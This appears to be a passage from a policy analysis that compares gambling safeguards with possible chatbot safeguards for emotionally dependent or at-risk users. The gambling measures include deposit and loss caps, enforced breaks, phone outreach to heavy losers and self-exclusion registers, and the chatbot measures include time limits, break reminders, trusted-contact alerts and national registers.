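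British gambling operators have already faced this problem. Some responded automatically when a vulnerability check found a court judgment over an unpaid debt, but a single judgment can concern a small or disputed bill. Webster and Sutcliffe reminded operators that they need not freeze an account over one, and suggested a temporary deposit limit while staff investigate. A few operators also worried that customers would move to competitors. A chatbot user who feels accused of being unwell could switch within a minute, possibly to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues likewise favour graduated responses, triggered by several signs that recur together rather than by a single message.

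Flagging also intrudes on users' privacy. A gambling score uses transactions that the operator must record anyway. Credit records are more sensitive, so Rhodes argues that operators should see them only when a customer's spending is high, and the Commission's planned rules would forbid any commercial use of them. Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than either, since users may mention an affair, a diagnosis or a suicidal thought that they have told nobody else about.

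The company's computers have to process these messages anyway to answer them, but flagging adds a judgement about the person, such as "possible psychosis", which could leak or end up in a court case. People who know about the flagging may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have benefited from being pointed to help.

Researchers have limited the intrusion. No human read the conversations that Phang and colleagues classified, and Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own machines so no chats went to an outside AI company. But errors are harder to correct when no person reads the chats. To contest a flag, as British gamblers can, a user has to know it exists and may have to let a stranger read the conversation that triggered it.

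A company could also follow the British approach to credit records and analyse conversations closely only when someone's use is very heavy or rising fast. This would protect most people's privacy, but it would miss someone who uses a chatbot only once, in a crisis, and whose risk is apparent only from what they write.

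## Do limits on money or time reduce harm?

Compulsory limits on money seem to reduce large losses at the operators they cover, but some of the gambling moves elsewhere, and nobody appears to have measured how much harm the limits prevent. Voluntary limits have made little difference in trials, because few people set them and those who lose most tend to raise or remove theirs. A chatbot company would have to cap time or messages instead of money. Hardly any evidence shows whether such caps reduce harm, and many of the harms described so far do not depend on long hours of use.

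### How limits differ

A deposit limit caps how much a player can pay into an account in a day, week or month. A loss limit caps how much they can lose, and a wager limit caps how much they can stake. Someone who deposits £100, wins £300 and then loses all £400 has stayed within £100 deposit and loss limits but has broken a £100 wager limit. A time limit caps how long a person can play.

Players can usually lower a voluntary limit at once but have to wait before raising it. A limit can be called compulsory either because every player must choose one, however high, or because the law sets a maximum. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules in 30 European countries in autumn 2024. Almost all had some rule on limits, but only 11 had compulsory limits of any kind and seven had a legal maximum on money. Ten had rules on time limits. The table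 shows some of the strictest rules.

| Country | Maximum | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €200 in deposits a week | Each operator separately |
| Finland | €2,000 in losses a month on fast games | The state monopoly |
| Germany | €1,000 in deposits a month | All licensed operators together |
| Netherlands | €700 in net deposits a month (€300 for young adults) | Each operator separately |
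| Norway | 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) in losses a month | Each of two monopolies |

Germany was the only country with a maximum that applied across competing operators, which it enforces through a central register of players' limits. Players who prove they have enough money can still apply for a limit of up to €30,000 a month, but no more than 1% of an operator's active customers may have a limit above €10,000. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation of the German system because little research compares one set of rules with another.

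### Trials of voluntary limits

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) studied new customers of Paf, a gambling company from Finland's Åland Islands. Paf's website randomly assigned them to four groups. Three saw a prompt to set a deposit limit, either at registration, just before their first deposit or just after it, and the fourth saw no prompt. The 90-day follow-up covered the 4,328 customers who mainly played online slots.

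The prompts led many people to set a limit. Of those who saw the prompt at registration, 45% set one, compared with 39% of those who saw it before their first deposit, 22% of those who saw it after that deposit and 6.5% of those who saw none. But the prompted customers did not lose significantly less money than the others, and the same was true of the most active tenth.

This is partly because people could choose any limit and change it later. Between 29% and 41% of those who set a limit, depending on the group, raised or removed it, and these people lost more than those who kept theirs. Players who reached their limit saw a message with a link for changing it, although an increase took effect only after seven days.

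The trial is weaker evidence against limits themselves, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts led only about 29 more people in every 100 to set a limit. If those limits had cut their losses by a quarter, average losses would have fallen by about 7%. The estimated reduction for customers who lost money was about 8%, but the confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 7% higher, so the trial could not distinguish this from no effect. For the most active tenth, the interval ran from about 30% lower to 56% higher, so a useful effect on the heaviest players remains possible.

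Getting established customers to set limits is harder. In Heirene and Gainsbury's *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (2021), four Australian betting sites sent regular bettors an email or an in-account message. Some messages described deposit limits, while others said most users found them helpful or called them a great way to manage spending. Of the 22,743 people who received a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within five days, compared with three of the 3,817 (0.08%) who received none. The wording made no clear difference. Few people set limits partly because Australian sites already had to ask customers to set one or opt out, and these bettors had opted out.

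After setting a limit, people reduced their bets and losses more than a comparison group of 153 people who did not set one. The limits may not have caused this difference, because the researchers randomised the messages rather than the limits, and people who set a limit have probably already decided to cut back. The difference appeared only among people who had been losing low to moderate amounts. Among those with the highest losses, only 17 had not set a limit, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

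British gambling sites often list possible deposit limits in a menu that runs to thousands of pounds, or on some sites hundreds of thousands. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested whether the design of these menus leads people to set their limits too high. In spring 2020, the team invited 45,000 bet365 customers without a deposit limit to set one, and randomly showed them the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts or an empty box to fill in.

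Only 4% set a limit. Those who saw the lower amounts or the empty box chose limits about 45% lower than those who saw the usual menu. They also deposited an estimated 4% and 18% less, respectively, over the next 30 days, but neither difference was statistically significant. Many of the limits may have been too high to reduce deposits. The median limit with the empty box was £7.10 a day, or £213 over 30 days, while the median customer in the whole sample deposited £100.

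The people who most needed a limit were again the least likely to keep it. Customers who removed theirs during the trial lost an average of £248 in the 30 days, compared with £79 for those who kept it. In a second trial, the Behavioural Insights Team added features meant to make people commit to their limits, and fewer people set one. It also reports that about one in five gambling accounts has a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits are above £50,000.

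A voluntary limit may still help someone who wants to stop at a certain amount but struggles to do so mid-game. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which people who set limits they could not exceed cut their spending more than people who set limits they could. But voluntary limits don't reliably protect the heaviest gamblers, who can decline to set them.

### Why a compulsory cap acts on the tail

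A legal cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If person i would lose xᵢ in a month and the cap is c, the cap reduces that person's losses by max(xᵢ − c, 0).

Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers. In a month, 900 of them lose £20 each, 80 lose £400 and 20 lose £2,500, for a total of £100,000.

| Monthly cap | Players it stops | Share of all losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 20 | 10% |
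| £1,000 | 20 | 30% |
| £250 | 100 | 57% |

The £1,000 cap removes almost a third of the losses while affecting only 2% of players, and the operator doesn't need an early-warning flag to decide whom to stop. But it doesn't help the 80 people who each lose £400, some of whom may be unable to afford it.

Real caps can affect even fewer people. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 bwin sports bettors (0.3%) exceeded the company's own deposit limits in two years. Their betting did not improve afterwards and was slightly worse on some measures. A lower cap affects more people. Norway's Norsk Tipping decided to lower its monthly loss cap for customers under 20 to 2,000 kroner (about €170). Around 2,000 of its 30,000 customers of that age had lost more than this in at least one month of the previous year, according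 to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*.

The right limit also differs from person to person. *One size does not fit all* argues that a single limit may be too high to protect people on low incomes and too restrictive for people on high incomes, and proposes limits based on income. In the example above, the 20 heaviest players can still lose £1,000 a month each, which would be a month's rent for some and a minor expense for others.

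The calculation also assumes that nobody gets around the cap. If the cap applies to each operator separately, someone who used to lose £2,500 at one site can open accounts at three and lose just as much. If all 20 heavy players did this, the cap would not reduce losses.

### What followed Norway's limits

In 2016 Norsk Tipping became the first operator to impose a maximum loss across all its games. Norway extended the requirement to its horse-betting monopoly, Norsk Rikstoto, in 2021. Gaming Intelligence reports that Norsk Tipping later lowered its monthly maximum loss to 3,000 kroner for customers aged 20 and 21 and 5,000 kroner for those aged 22 to 24.

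The number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to about 23,000, according to a University of Bergen study described in Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*. The original cap can't explain this fall by itself, because it was already in force in 2019. Norsk Tipping lowered its limits after that, but the authorities also restricted advertising by foreign gambling companies and payments to them, and the regulator credited those measures.

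Researchers have also asked whether players switched to other operators. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers in which four-fifths approved of the new limit and very few gambled with other operators after reaching it. This is encouraging, but the survey would have missed anyone who had already left for a foreign site. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* reports that three years after the limit began, people with gambling problems still accounted for a much larger share of turnover at foreign operators than at legal ones.

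The director of Norway's gambling regulator told Focus Gaming News (*Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*) that foreign online casinos cause most of the country's gambling problems, and that players who reach their limits at Norsk Tipping might move to them. The regulator repeated the warning in May 2026 as more people played Norsk Tipping's own casino games, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026).

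The most detailed recent study of Norway's limits, *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025), examined the amounts that people chose below the maximum. It used the records of 104,413 people who bet with Norsk Rikstoto in both 2021 and 2023. Two-thirds had set a monthly limit of 5,000 kroner or less in 2021, and the operator's algorithm later rated 2% of them as having a moderate or high risk of gambling problems. The figure was 46% among those with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner.

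We calculate from the published averages that this high-limit group made up 11% of customers but accounted for about 53% of the net losses in 2023 and 59% of the customers at moderate or high risk. Heavy losses and risk therefore overlap substantially, but this is partly because the algorithm takes losses and changes to limits into account when it rates risk.

The high-limit group's median loss for the whole year was about 21,000 kroner, little more than the cap for a single month, so the cap probably seldom stopped most of them. Tørdal and colleagues' results show that the limit someone chooses can serve as an early warning, but they can't show that the limit reduces harm because the study had no comparison group without a cap.

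### What followed the Dutch limits

Since October 2024, the Dutch gambling regulator, the Ksa, has expected operators to block further deposits when a customer's net deposits pass €700 in a month, or €300 for young adults, unless the customer can afford more. The Ksa's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) provides a clearer comparison of the months before and after the change.

The share of accounts that lost more than €1,000 in a month dropped immediately from 3.9% to 0.9%, and their share of operators' revenue from 74% to 21%. The average loss per account fell by about 30%, from €116 a month to €81. In May 2025, total legal revenue was 16% lower than just before the change. Forrest and McHale had warned that hard limits could threaten the survival of operators that depend on high spenders, but the Dutch market shrank much less than the fall in large losses would suggest.

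Suppose legal revenue before the change was €100, of which €74 came from accounts with losses above €1,000. After the change, revenue was about €84, of which about €18 came from such accounts. By this rough calculation, revenue from all other accounts must have risen from €26 to about €66. The policy intended some of this increase, since a player who now loses €700 instead of €1,500 moves into the lower group. But some of it could come from heavy players who spread the same losses over several accounts.

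The limits apply to each account, and Ksa suspects that some players are trying to avoid them by using several accounts. Its *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) finds that the number of accounts in use grew during 2025, to 1.38 million, while the number of players did not. The average player used 3.2 legal operators in the second half of 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier. The average monthly loss per person also rose slightly during 2025, from €117 to €124, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*.

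Other players may have moved to illegal sites. Google searches for such sites rose by 23% after October 2024, and Ksa estimates that legal operators now receive about 53% of the money lost online, even though more than 90% of players use them. Ksa's estimate relies on search volumes and is uncertain. According to SBC News (2026), the Dutch trade association VNLOK argues that high-value players in particular are leaving. A rise in gambling tax in January 2025 may also have made legal sites less attractive. Still, the heaviest customers of illegal sites are the people a cap is supposed to protect, and they lose the other safeguards when they leave legal sites.

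None of these figures measures harm directly. Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg (2022), in *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*, at least asked gamblers about a temporary weekly deposit limit in Sweden. Of the 372 who knew the limit had affected them, 38.7% believed it had reduced their gambling. Tracking debts, distress or self-exclusions among people just above and just below a cap would provide more convincing evidence.

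### China's limits on gaming time

Time limits have a weaker record than money limits in gambling. Tørdal and colleagues cite an Austrian study of 5,000 players who chose to set limits, in which money limits usually changed gambling more than time limits did, probably because a player with less time can place larger bets. A chatbot user has no obvious way to make up for lost time in this way, so video games are a closer comparison.

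China has run the largest test of time limits. In 2019 the government told gaming companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, allowed only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 rules. Heavy play did not fall. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rules as before, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter in practice.

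One objection is that the data did not separate minors from adults, whose playing time was not limited. If a fifth of the accounts belonged to minors, and minors were as likely as adults to play heavily, then ending all heavy play by minors would have reduced heavy play overall by only a fifth. A rise in heavy play among adults could have hidden that drop.

The study also covered only one segment of the industry, and other companies may have enforced the rules more strictly. Tencent, China's largest gaming company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its domestic games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a child who plays on a parent's account counts as an adult in these figures, so the true fall was probably smaller.

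The study is therefore good evidence that the rules did not reduce heavy play across the games it covered, but weak evidence about how a 90-minute limit affects minors when a company actually enforces it. The overall effect may matter more to a regulator, because in practice children would be able to avoid the limit by using a parent's login.

### Time limits on chatbots

Character.AI briefly tried a time limit. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day, and said it would lower the limit further. The company does not appear to have published how this affected these users' wellbeing or whether they moved to other chatbots. The effects of the limit would also be hard to separate from those of the ban it led up to.

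The Addictive Design Act, a US bill from July 2026, includes the same two-hour limit on chatbot conversations. OpenAI's parental controls instead let parents choose hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Many companies also cap the number of messages that free users can send, mainly to control costs. They could use these caps to study what happens when an emotionally dependent user has to stop, but none seems to have published such a study.

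A two-hour daily limit would affect very few people. In the monitoring-app study, the American children who used generative AI apps averaged less than three minutes a day on them. Among the ten imaginary users at the start, the limit could affect only J, who spends 80 hours a month with chatbots. It would still allow J 60 hours in a 30-day month, and it would not help C, the light user who got a dangerous answer in a crisis.

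Such a limit could make a large difference to the few people it affected. A limit of two hours a day would have kept Allan Brooks to 42 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks, instead of about 300. He would also have had more time to sleep and talk to other people, though no one can know whether that would have ended his delusion.

The case for a limit is much weaker for ordinary attachment and dependence, which can develop without long sessions. A limit low enough to affect most of the people with these problems would also stop a great many users who do not have them.

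A company could instead limit the length of each conversation. Chatbots tend to behave worse in long conversations, so making users start a new one after two hours might improve the replies even if they kept talking all day. This would work less well if the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People could get around a chatbot limit even more easily than a gambling limit. Opening another gambling account usually requires proof of identity and a way to pay, but many chatbots are free and require neither. A limit across all companies, like Germany's deposit limit, would need a central register of who uses which chatbot and for how long. The register would seriously reduce everyone's privacy, and it still would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

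### When a time limit could do harm

A time limit could cut off a chatbot user who is describing suicidal thoughts, whereas a gambler who is stopped rarely loses anything they need that night. The chatbot user would lose whatever support the conversation was giving, possibly when nobody else is awake, and may feel rejected. Even an unreliable chatbot might have been about to suggest a helpline.

A company could let conversations continue past the limit when someone seems to be in crisis, but it would have to analyse what people write, and it would still miss some crises. Users might also learn that expressing despair gets them more time, which would make real crises harder to recognise and could encourage people to dwell on their distress. It seems safer to warn users well before the limit and, once they reach it, to end the conversation with the companion but keep a basic route to crisis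 support open.

A time limit that ignores why people use a chatbot would also affect programmers, translators and students who use one all day. Some disabled people may rely on one to write or communicate. These users could easily outnumber emotionally dependent people among those who exceed two hours a day. Exempting paid or business accounts would solve part of the problem, but a dependent user could then buy more time.

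Limits therefore suit companion apps better than general assistants, and teenagers better than adults. Long use of a companion app is more likely to be emotional, and a limit is less likely to interrupt someone's job. But some isolated users may have little other company, and the survey of Character.AI users found no evidence that intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few close contacts. Before imposing a limit on isolated users, a company could test it in a randomized trial and ask users with and without the limit about their sleep, loneliness and use of other chatbots.

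## Do reminders, breaks, personal contact and self-exclusion reduce harm?

Personal contact has the best evidence of the four safeguards. In a randomised trial in Norway, a short phone call led people with very large losses to gamble less for at least a year. Pop-up messages have had mixed results, the effects of enforced breaks have mostly faded, and people who exclude themselves from gambling can still find places to gamble. Companies and governments have introduced chatbot versions of reminders and personal contact, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether they reduce harm.

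### Pop-up messages in gambling

A pop-up interrupts play with a message that the player can close and then keep playing. The trigger may be time, money or the number of bets. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* describes a test with real gamblers in which the message appeared only after 1,000 slot games in a row.

Reviewers disagree about how well these messages work. A meta-analysis, *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, found a moderate effect on how people gamble and what they believe about gambling, but warned that the result might not apply to real gambling. A 2024 review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, called the evidence on generic messages mixed. Five of the nine studies it found used simulated games, which people may find easier to leave than a machine on which they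 have just lost money.

The wording of messages seems to matter, though not consistently. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you need to think about a break?" changed players' behaviour more than plain information did. But the 2024 review describes a study in which negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling.

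The same review describes an experiment in which players who saw a warning while winning made the fewest spins, but those who saw one while losing did not cut back. If this holds more widely, pop-ups work least well on people chasing their losses, who probably need them most.

It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) note in *Reaching Out to Big Losers* that studies of messages and similar tools have found short-term effects, but that follow-up has generally been short. Players who stop to think at the first pop-up may close later ones without reading them.

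### Reminders from chatbots

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which does not state the interval or report any results. Laws in California, New York and China are more specific.

| | Who must get the reminder | When | What it must tell them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing conversation | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | In force; a law signed in September amends this section |
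| New York, companion law | All users | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours of continuing conversation | That they are not communicating with a human | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| China, Interim Measures | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | To watch how long they spend | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) does not require the company to suggest a break.

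Summaries of the Chinese rule differ on who should receive the two-hour reminder. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the reminder applies to every user, and signs of dependence trigger a separate pop-up saying that the content comes from an AI. The translation is probably the better guide because it follows the rules sentence by sentence.

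Each of the three laws covers only some chatbots. California's applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's applies to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the New York law excludes systems used primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency. China's covers services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exempts work assistants and question-answering tools that don't offer it.

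A general assistant such as ChatGPT might therefore be covered by one law but not another. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, argues that policy should not distinguish companion apps from other chatbots people use for companionship. According to the report, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

Reminders every two or three hours will reach few people, because most sessions with companion chatbots are much shorter. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day for five minutes each time spends over three hours on it, but may never see a reminder that appears only after hours of continuous use. Yet frequent use was more closely tied to feeling dependent than long sessions were.

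The content of the message may be a bigger weakness than the interval. Allan Brooks, who talked to a chatbot for 300 hours, would have seen up to 100 notices under New York's rule. But he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, so he evidently knew he was using a company's software. Participants in the British trial also knew they were talking to an AI, and those with warm versions still became more attached. A reminder about time at least tells people something they may have lost track of.

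These laws will not produce much evidence on their own. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will show how often the notice appeared but not whether anyone called the helpline. A company could learn more by randomly varying the interval and wording of its reminders, then asking users about their sleep and mood a month later.

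### Enforced breaks

An enforced break stops play for a set time, and players can't skip it. In Norway, Norsk Tipping stops its slot-like video lottery terminals for 90 seconds after an hour of play. In a study of 7,190 players of these machines (*The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*), the break had no significant effect on how long people played or how much they staked in their next session, and interrupted players spent more over the following 24 hours.

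The comparison behind this apparent rebound was poor. The researchers matched players whom the machine stopped at 60 minutes with similar people who had chosen to stop just before then. Those who chose to stop had had enough, while many of the interrupted players would have gone on. Their higher spending the next day may be gambling they would have done anyway.

Randomising the length of the break avoids this problem. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, assigned 21,129 of Norsk Tipping's online customers to eight groups and compared breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes and 15 minutes after an hour of continuous play.

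In a randomised experiment with Norwegian gamblers, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* found that the longer the mandatory break, the longer people voluntarily stayed away afterwards. The effect was strongest among "hurried" gamblers, who usually started again soon after a short break. Players accepted breaks of up to 15 minutes. But most of the benefit disappeared when the experiment ended and the 90-second break returned, so the longer breaks did not create lasting habits.

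A player can also return after an hour and place larger bets, so staying away longer doesn't necessarily reduce losses. The results support making breaks at least several minutes long, but they don't show that such breaks prevent debt or distress.

No chatbot company appears to have tested enforced breaks, though message caps on free accounts and outages create them by accident. A break might help someone who has been talking all night notice the time and go to bed. It would do less about chatbots' tendency to behave worse in long conversations, because the user could resume the same conversation afterwards.

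The Norwegian result may be due to the logout button on the pop-up announcing the break, which gave people an easy chance to stop. Chatbots can make stopping harder by asking another question or objecting when a user says goodbye. China's rules require the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or button, and forbid it from trying to keep the conversation going. This requires almost no effort from users and wouldn't interrupt anyone who wants to continue.

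### Phone calls to the biggest losers

The most direct test of a safeguard aimed at the heaviest losers is a Norwegian trial of personal contact. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports its results after a year. The researchers began with the 10,000 Norsk Tipping customers who had lost most in the previous 12 months, the top 0.5%. From these they formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, with ages within five years and losses within 10% of each other. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. Participants had lost an average of 88,197 kroner (about €7,500) in 2016.

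The callers were Norsk Tipping staff trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. They told customers that the company was calling the people who had lost most. They asked customers to guess how much they had won or lost in the past year and offered to tell them the real figure. Then they encouraged customers to think about their gambling and helped those who wanted to set a limit or take a break. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter matched the content of the calls as closely as possible.

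The main outcome was theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share the game keeps on average. Someone who stakes 1,000 kroner on a game that pays back 90% has a theoretical loss of 100 kroner, whether they win or lose. This measure removes the effect of luck, which would otherwise obscure the differences between groups. The table shows how far theoretical loss fell. The 12-week figures are from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*.

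| | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 weeks | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| Over one year | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The customers whom nobody contacted also reduced their gambling, probably because the researchers chose people after an unusually bad year. Without a comparison group, an operator would have attributed the whole 30% reduction to the calls, instead of 23 percentage points. If actual losses fell in proportion, a six-minute call reduced them by about 20,000 kroner (€1,700) per person over the year, which is a large effect for such a short call.

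The one-year figures cover only the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. People who answer the phone and agree to discuss their losses may be readier to change than those who don't, and the comparison group included both. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 people assigned to receive one. If the others changed no more than people who weren't contacted, the average effect across everyone assigned a call was about 15 points. That is still substantial, and calls clearly did better than no contact when the researchers kept everyone in their originally assigned group.

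The call worked better than the letter for most kinds of gambler, including those who mainly played casino games or bet on sports. The two worked about equally well for people who mainly played lotteries. At the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the heavy casino players ready to act, compared with 26% of the heavy lottery players. Jonsson and colleagues treat these differences as preliminary, but they suggest that an operator could send letters to some customers and call others.

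The trial measured how much people gambled, but the researchers didn't ask about harms such as debts, damaged relationships or symptoms of problem gambling. Some of those who cut back may therefore have been wealthy people who were never in trouble. The researchers also had no records of gambling with other operators. Norsk Tipping had almost 80% of the regulated market, and more than 93% of participants were still its customers a year later, but some could have moved part of their betting to foreign sites.

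A second limitation is that the state owns Norsk Tipping. A private operator that calls its highest-spending customers to suggest they spend less is giving up revenue, so its staff may not try as hard. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study, notes that there are few studies of such calls and that the Norwegian findings need replication, but it also took place at a state-owned company.

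### Could a chatbot company do the same?

The number of calls would be large but not impossible. The top 0.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 4.5 million people, and a six-minute call to each would take 450,000 hours, or about 225 full-time staff for a year. A company that charges a flat monthly fee would also lose less than a casino if its heaviest users cut back, and it would save on computing.

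Deciding what to tell people is harder. Gamblers seldom need an explanation of why losing 88,000 kroner matters, but a translator who learns that they spent 1,000 hours with ChatGPT may simply feel that the subscription was good value. The company would therefore have to select people by emotional use, which means analysing their conversations, or call only users of companion apps. It could then ask them how many hours they thought they had spent, tell them the real number and ask how they felt about it.

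Such a trial would be fairly easy to run at a companion app, with users randomly assigned to receive a call, a written message or no contact. The Norwegian letter had much less effect than the call despite similar content, so an automatic message may not be enough. A chatbot could also hold the conversation at almost no cost, but somebody who is too attached to a chatbot may need to hear from a person.

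### Trusted contacts

Chatbot companies and regulators have instead focused on alerting someone close to the user. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult ChatGPT user name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automatic monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in, without details from the chat.

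China's rules require companion services to collect an emergency contact, or a guardian's details, when people register. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires companies to alert parents (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and sets time limits for minors. Legislators named the law for Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

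| | Who hears from the company | Trigger | Does the user have to opt in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Tipping's trial | The gambler | Losses in the top 0.5% | No |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | An adult the user has chosen | Talk of self-harm that suggests serious risk | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | A guardian or emergency contact | Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or a major financial loss | No |
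| California's SB 1119 | A minor's parents | A threat of self-harm | No |

All three chatbot measures respond to what people write, not to how much they use the product, so they could help a light user in a crisis whom calls to the heaviest users would miss. But they intervene late. The Norwegian calls reached people who might have been months away from a crisis, while a trusted contact is not alerted about a user who is becoming isolated or deluded unless self-harm comes up. Brooks's conversations would probably not have triggered an alert.

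A voluntary scheme also depends on enough people signing up. If OpenAI's rate from October 2025 still holds, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If 4% of them had enrolled, the share of bet365 customers who set a deposit limit when invited, 54,000 would have a trusted contact, leaving almost 1.3 million without one. Reviewing those 54,000 cases at five minutes each would take more than 110 full-time reviewers, even without false alarms. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it presumably expects few people to enrol or sets the threshold for an alert much higher.

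Compulsory contacts solve low enrolment but may discourage honesty. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT will alert his parents may stop mentioning suicide to it, or switch to a chatbot that won't tell anyone. For some people, a parent or partner is also the source of the distress. Trusted Contact reduces both risks by letting users choose the contact and remove them at any time, though someone determined to hide a plan can also remove the contact. OpenAI cites expert advice that social connection protects against suicide, which is a good reason to try the feature, but it has given no figures on what happens after an alert.

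### Self-exclusion registers

Self-exclusion requires the most of the user, who has to decide to stop and then accept being locked out, but the company doesn't have to work out who is at risk. It can also protect people whom a safeguard for heavy losers would miss, including most of the self-excluders in British Columbia.

People who exclude themselves from one gambling site can open an account at another, as *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* points out. National registers are meant to prevent this. Britain's GAMSTOP covers licensed online operators, and Sweden's Spelpaus, which opened in January 2019, covers nearly all licensed gambling, online and in person.

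*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* describes Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register. People join with the country's official electronic identification and choose one, three or six months, or an unlimited period that they can end after a year. They can extend an exclusion but not cancel it. Licensed sites, run by around 80 companies, check the register every time somebody opens an account or logs in. The scheme does not cover small restaurant casinos or lottery tickets sold in shops.

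*Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* reports that 19,900 people joined Sweden's system in its first month. By September 2022, almost 80,000 people, about 1% of Swedish adults, were excluded at the same time, and two-thirds of them had chosen an unlimited period.

The register's main weakness is that people can still gamble where it doesn't apply. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* calls the rates of relapse during exclusion concerning and identifies illegal and overseas sites as a way around the register. In earlier research it cites, people broke their exclusion mostly through the types of gambling that most often lead to treatment. Those who broke their exclusion may also have been more distressed and in greater need of treatment, though the numbers were small. Self-exclusion may therefore fail most often for the people with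 the worst problems.

Self-exclusion may still help, since somebody who relapses once on a foreign site in six months may have lost far less than they otherwise would. The reduction is hard to measure because people who join a register have already decided to stop, and some would have cut back without it. A fair test would compare them with people who were equally determined to stop but had no register to join, and researchers can hardly turn such people away.

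### What a chatbot register would need

Deleting a chatbot app is a weak form of self-exclusion, because the user can reinstall it a minute later. A company could do better by refusing to reopen an account for six months, but the user could open a new one with another email address or go to a competitor.

A national self-exclusion register would require every chatbot company to start checking all its users' identities to keep out the few people on the register. A safeguard meant for a few heavy users would therefore burden everyone. Sweden's gambling register, Spelpaus, works because Swedes already prove their identity to gamble and the state licenses the operators. A leak of the chatbot register could also embarrass the people on it by revealing that they feel unable to control their use. China comes closest to having what is needed, since its rules already require people to register for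 companion services.

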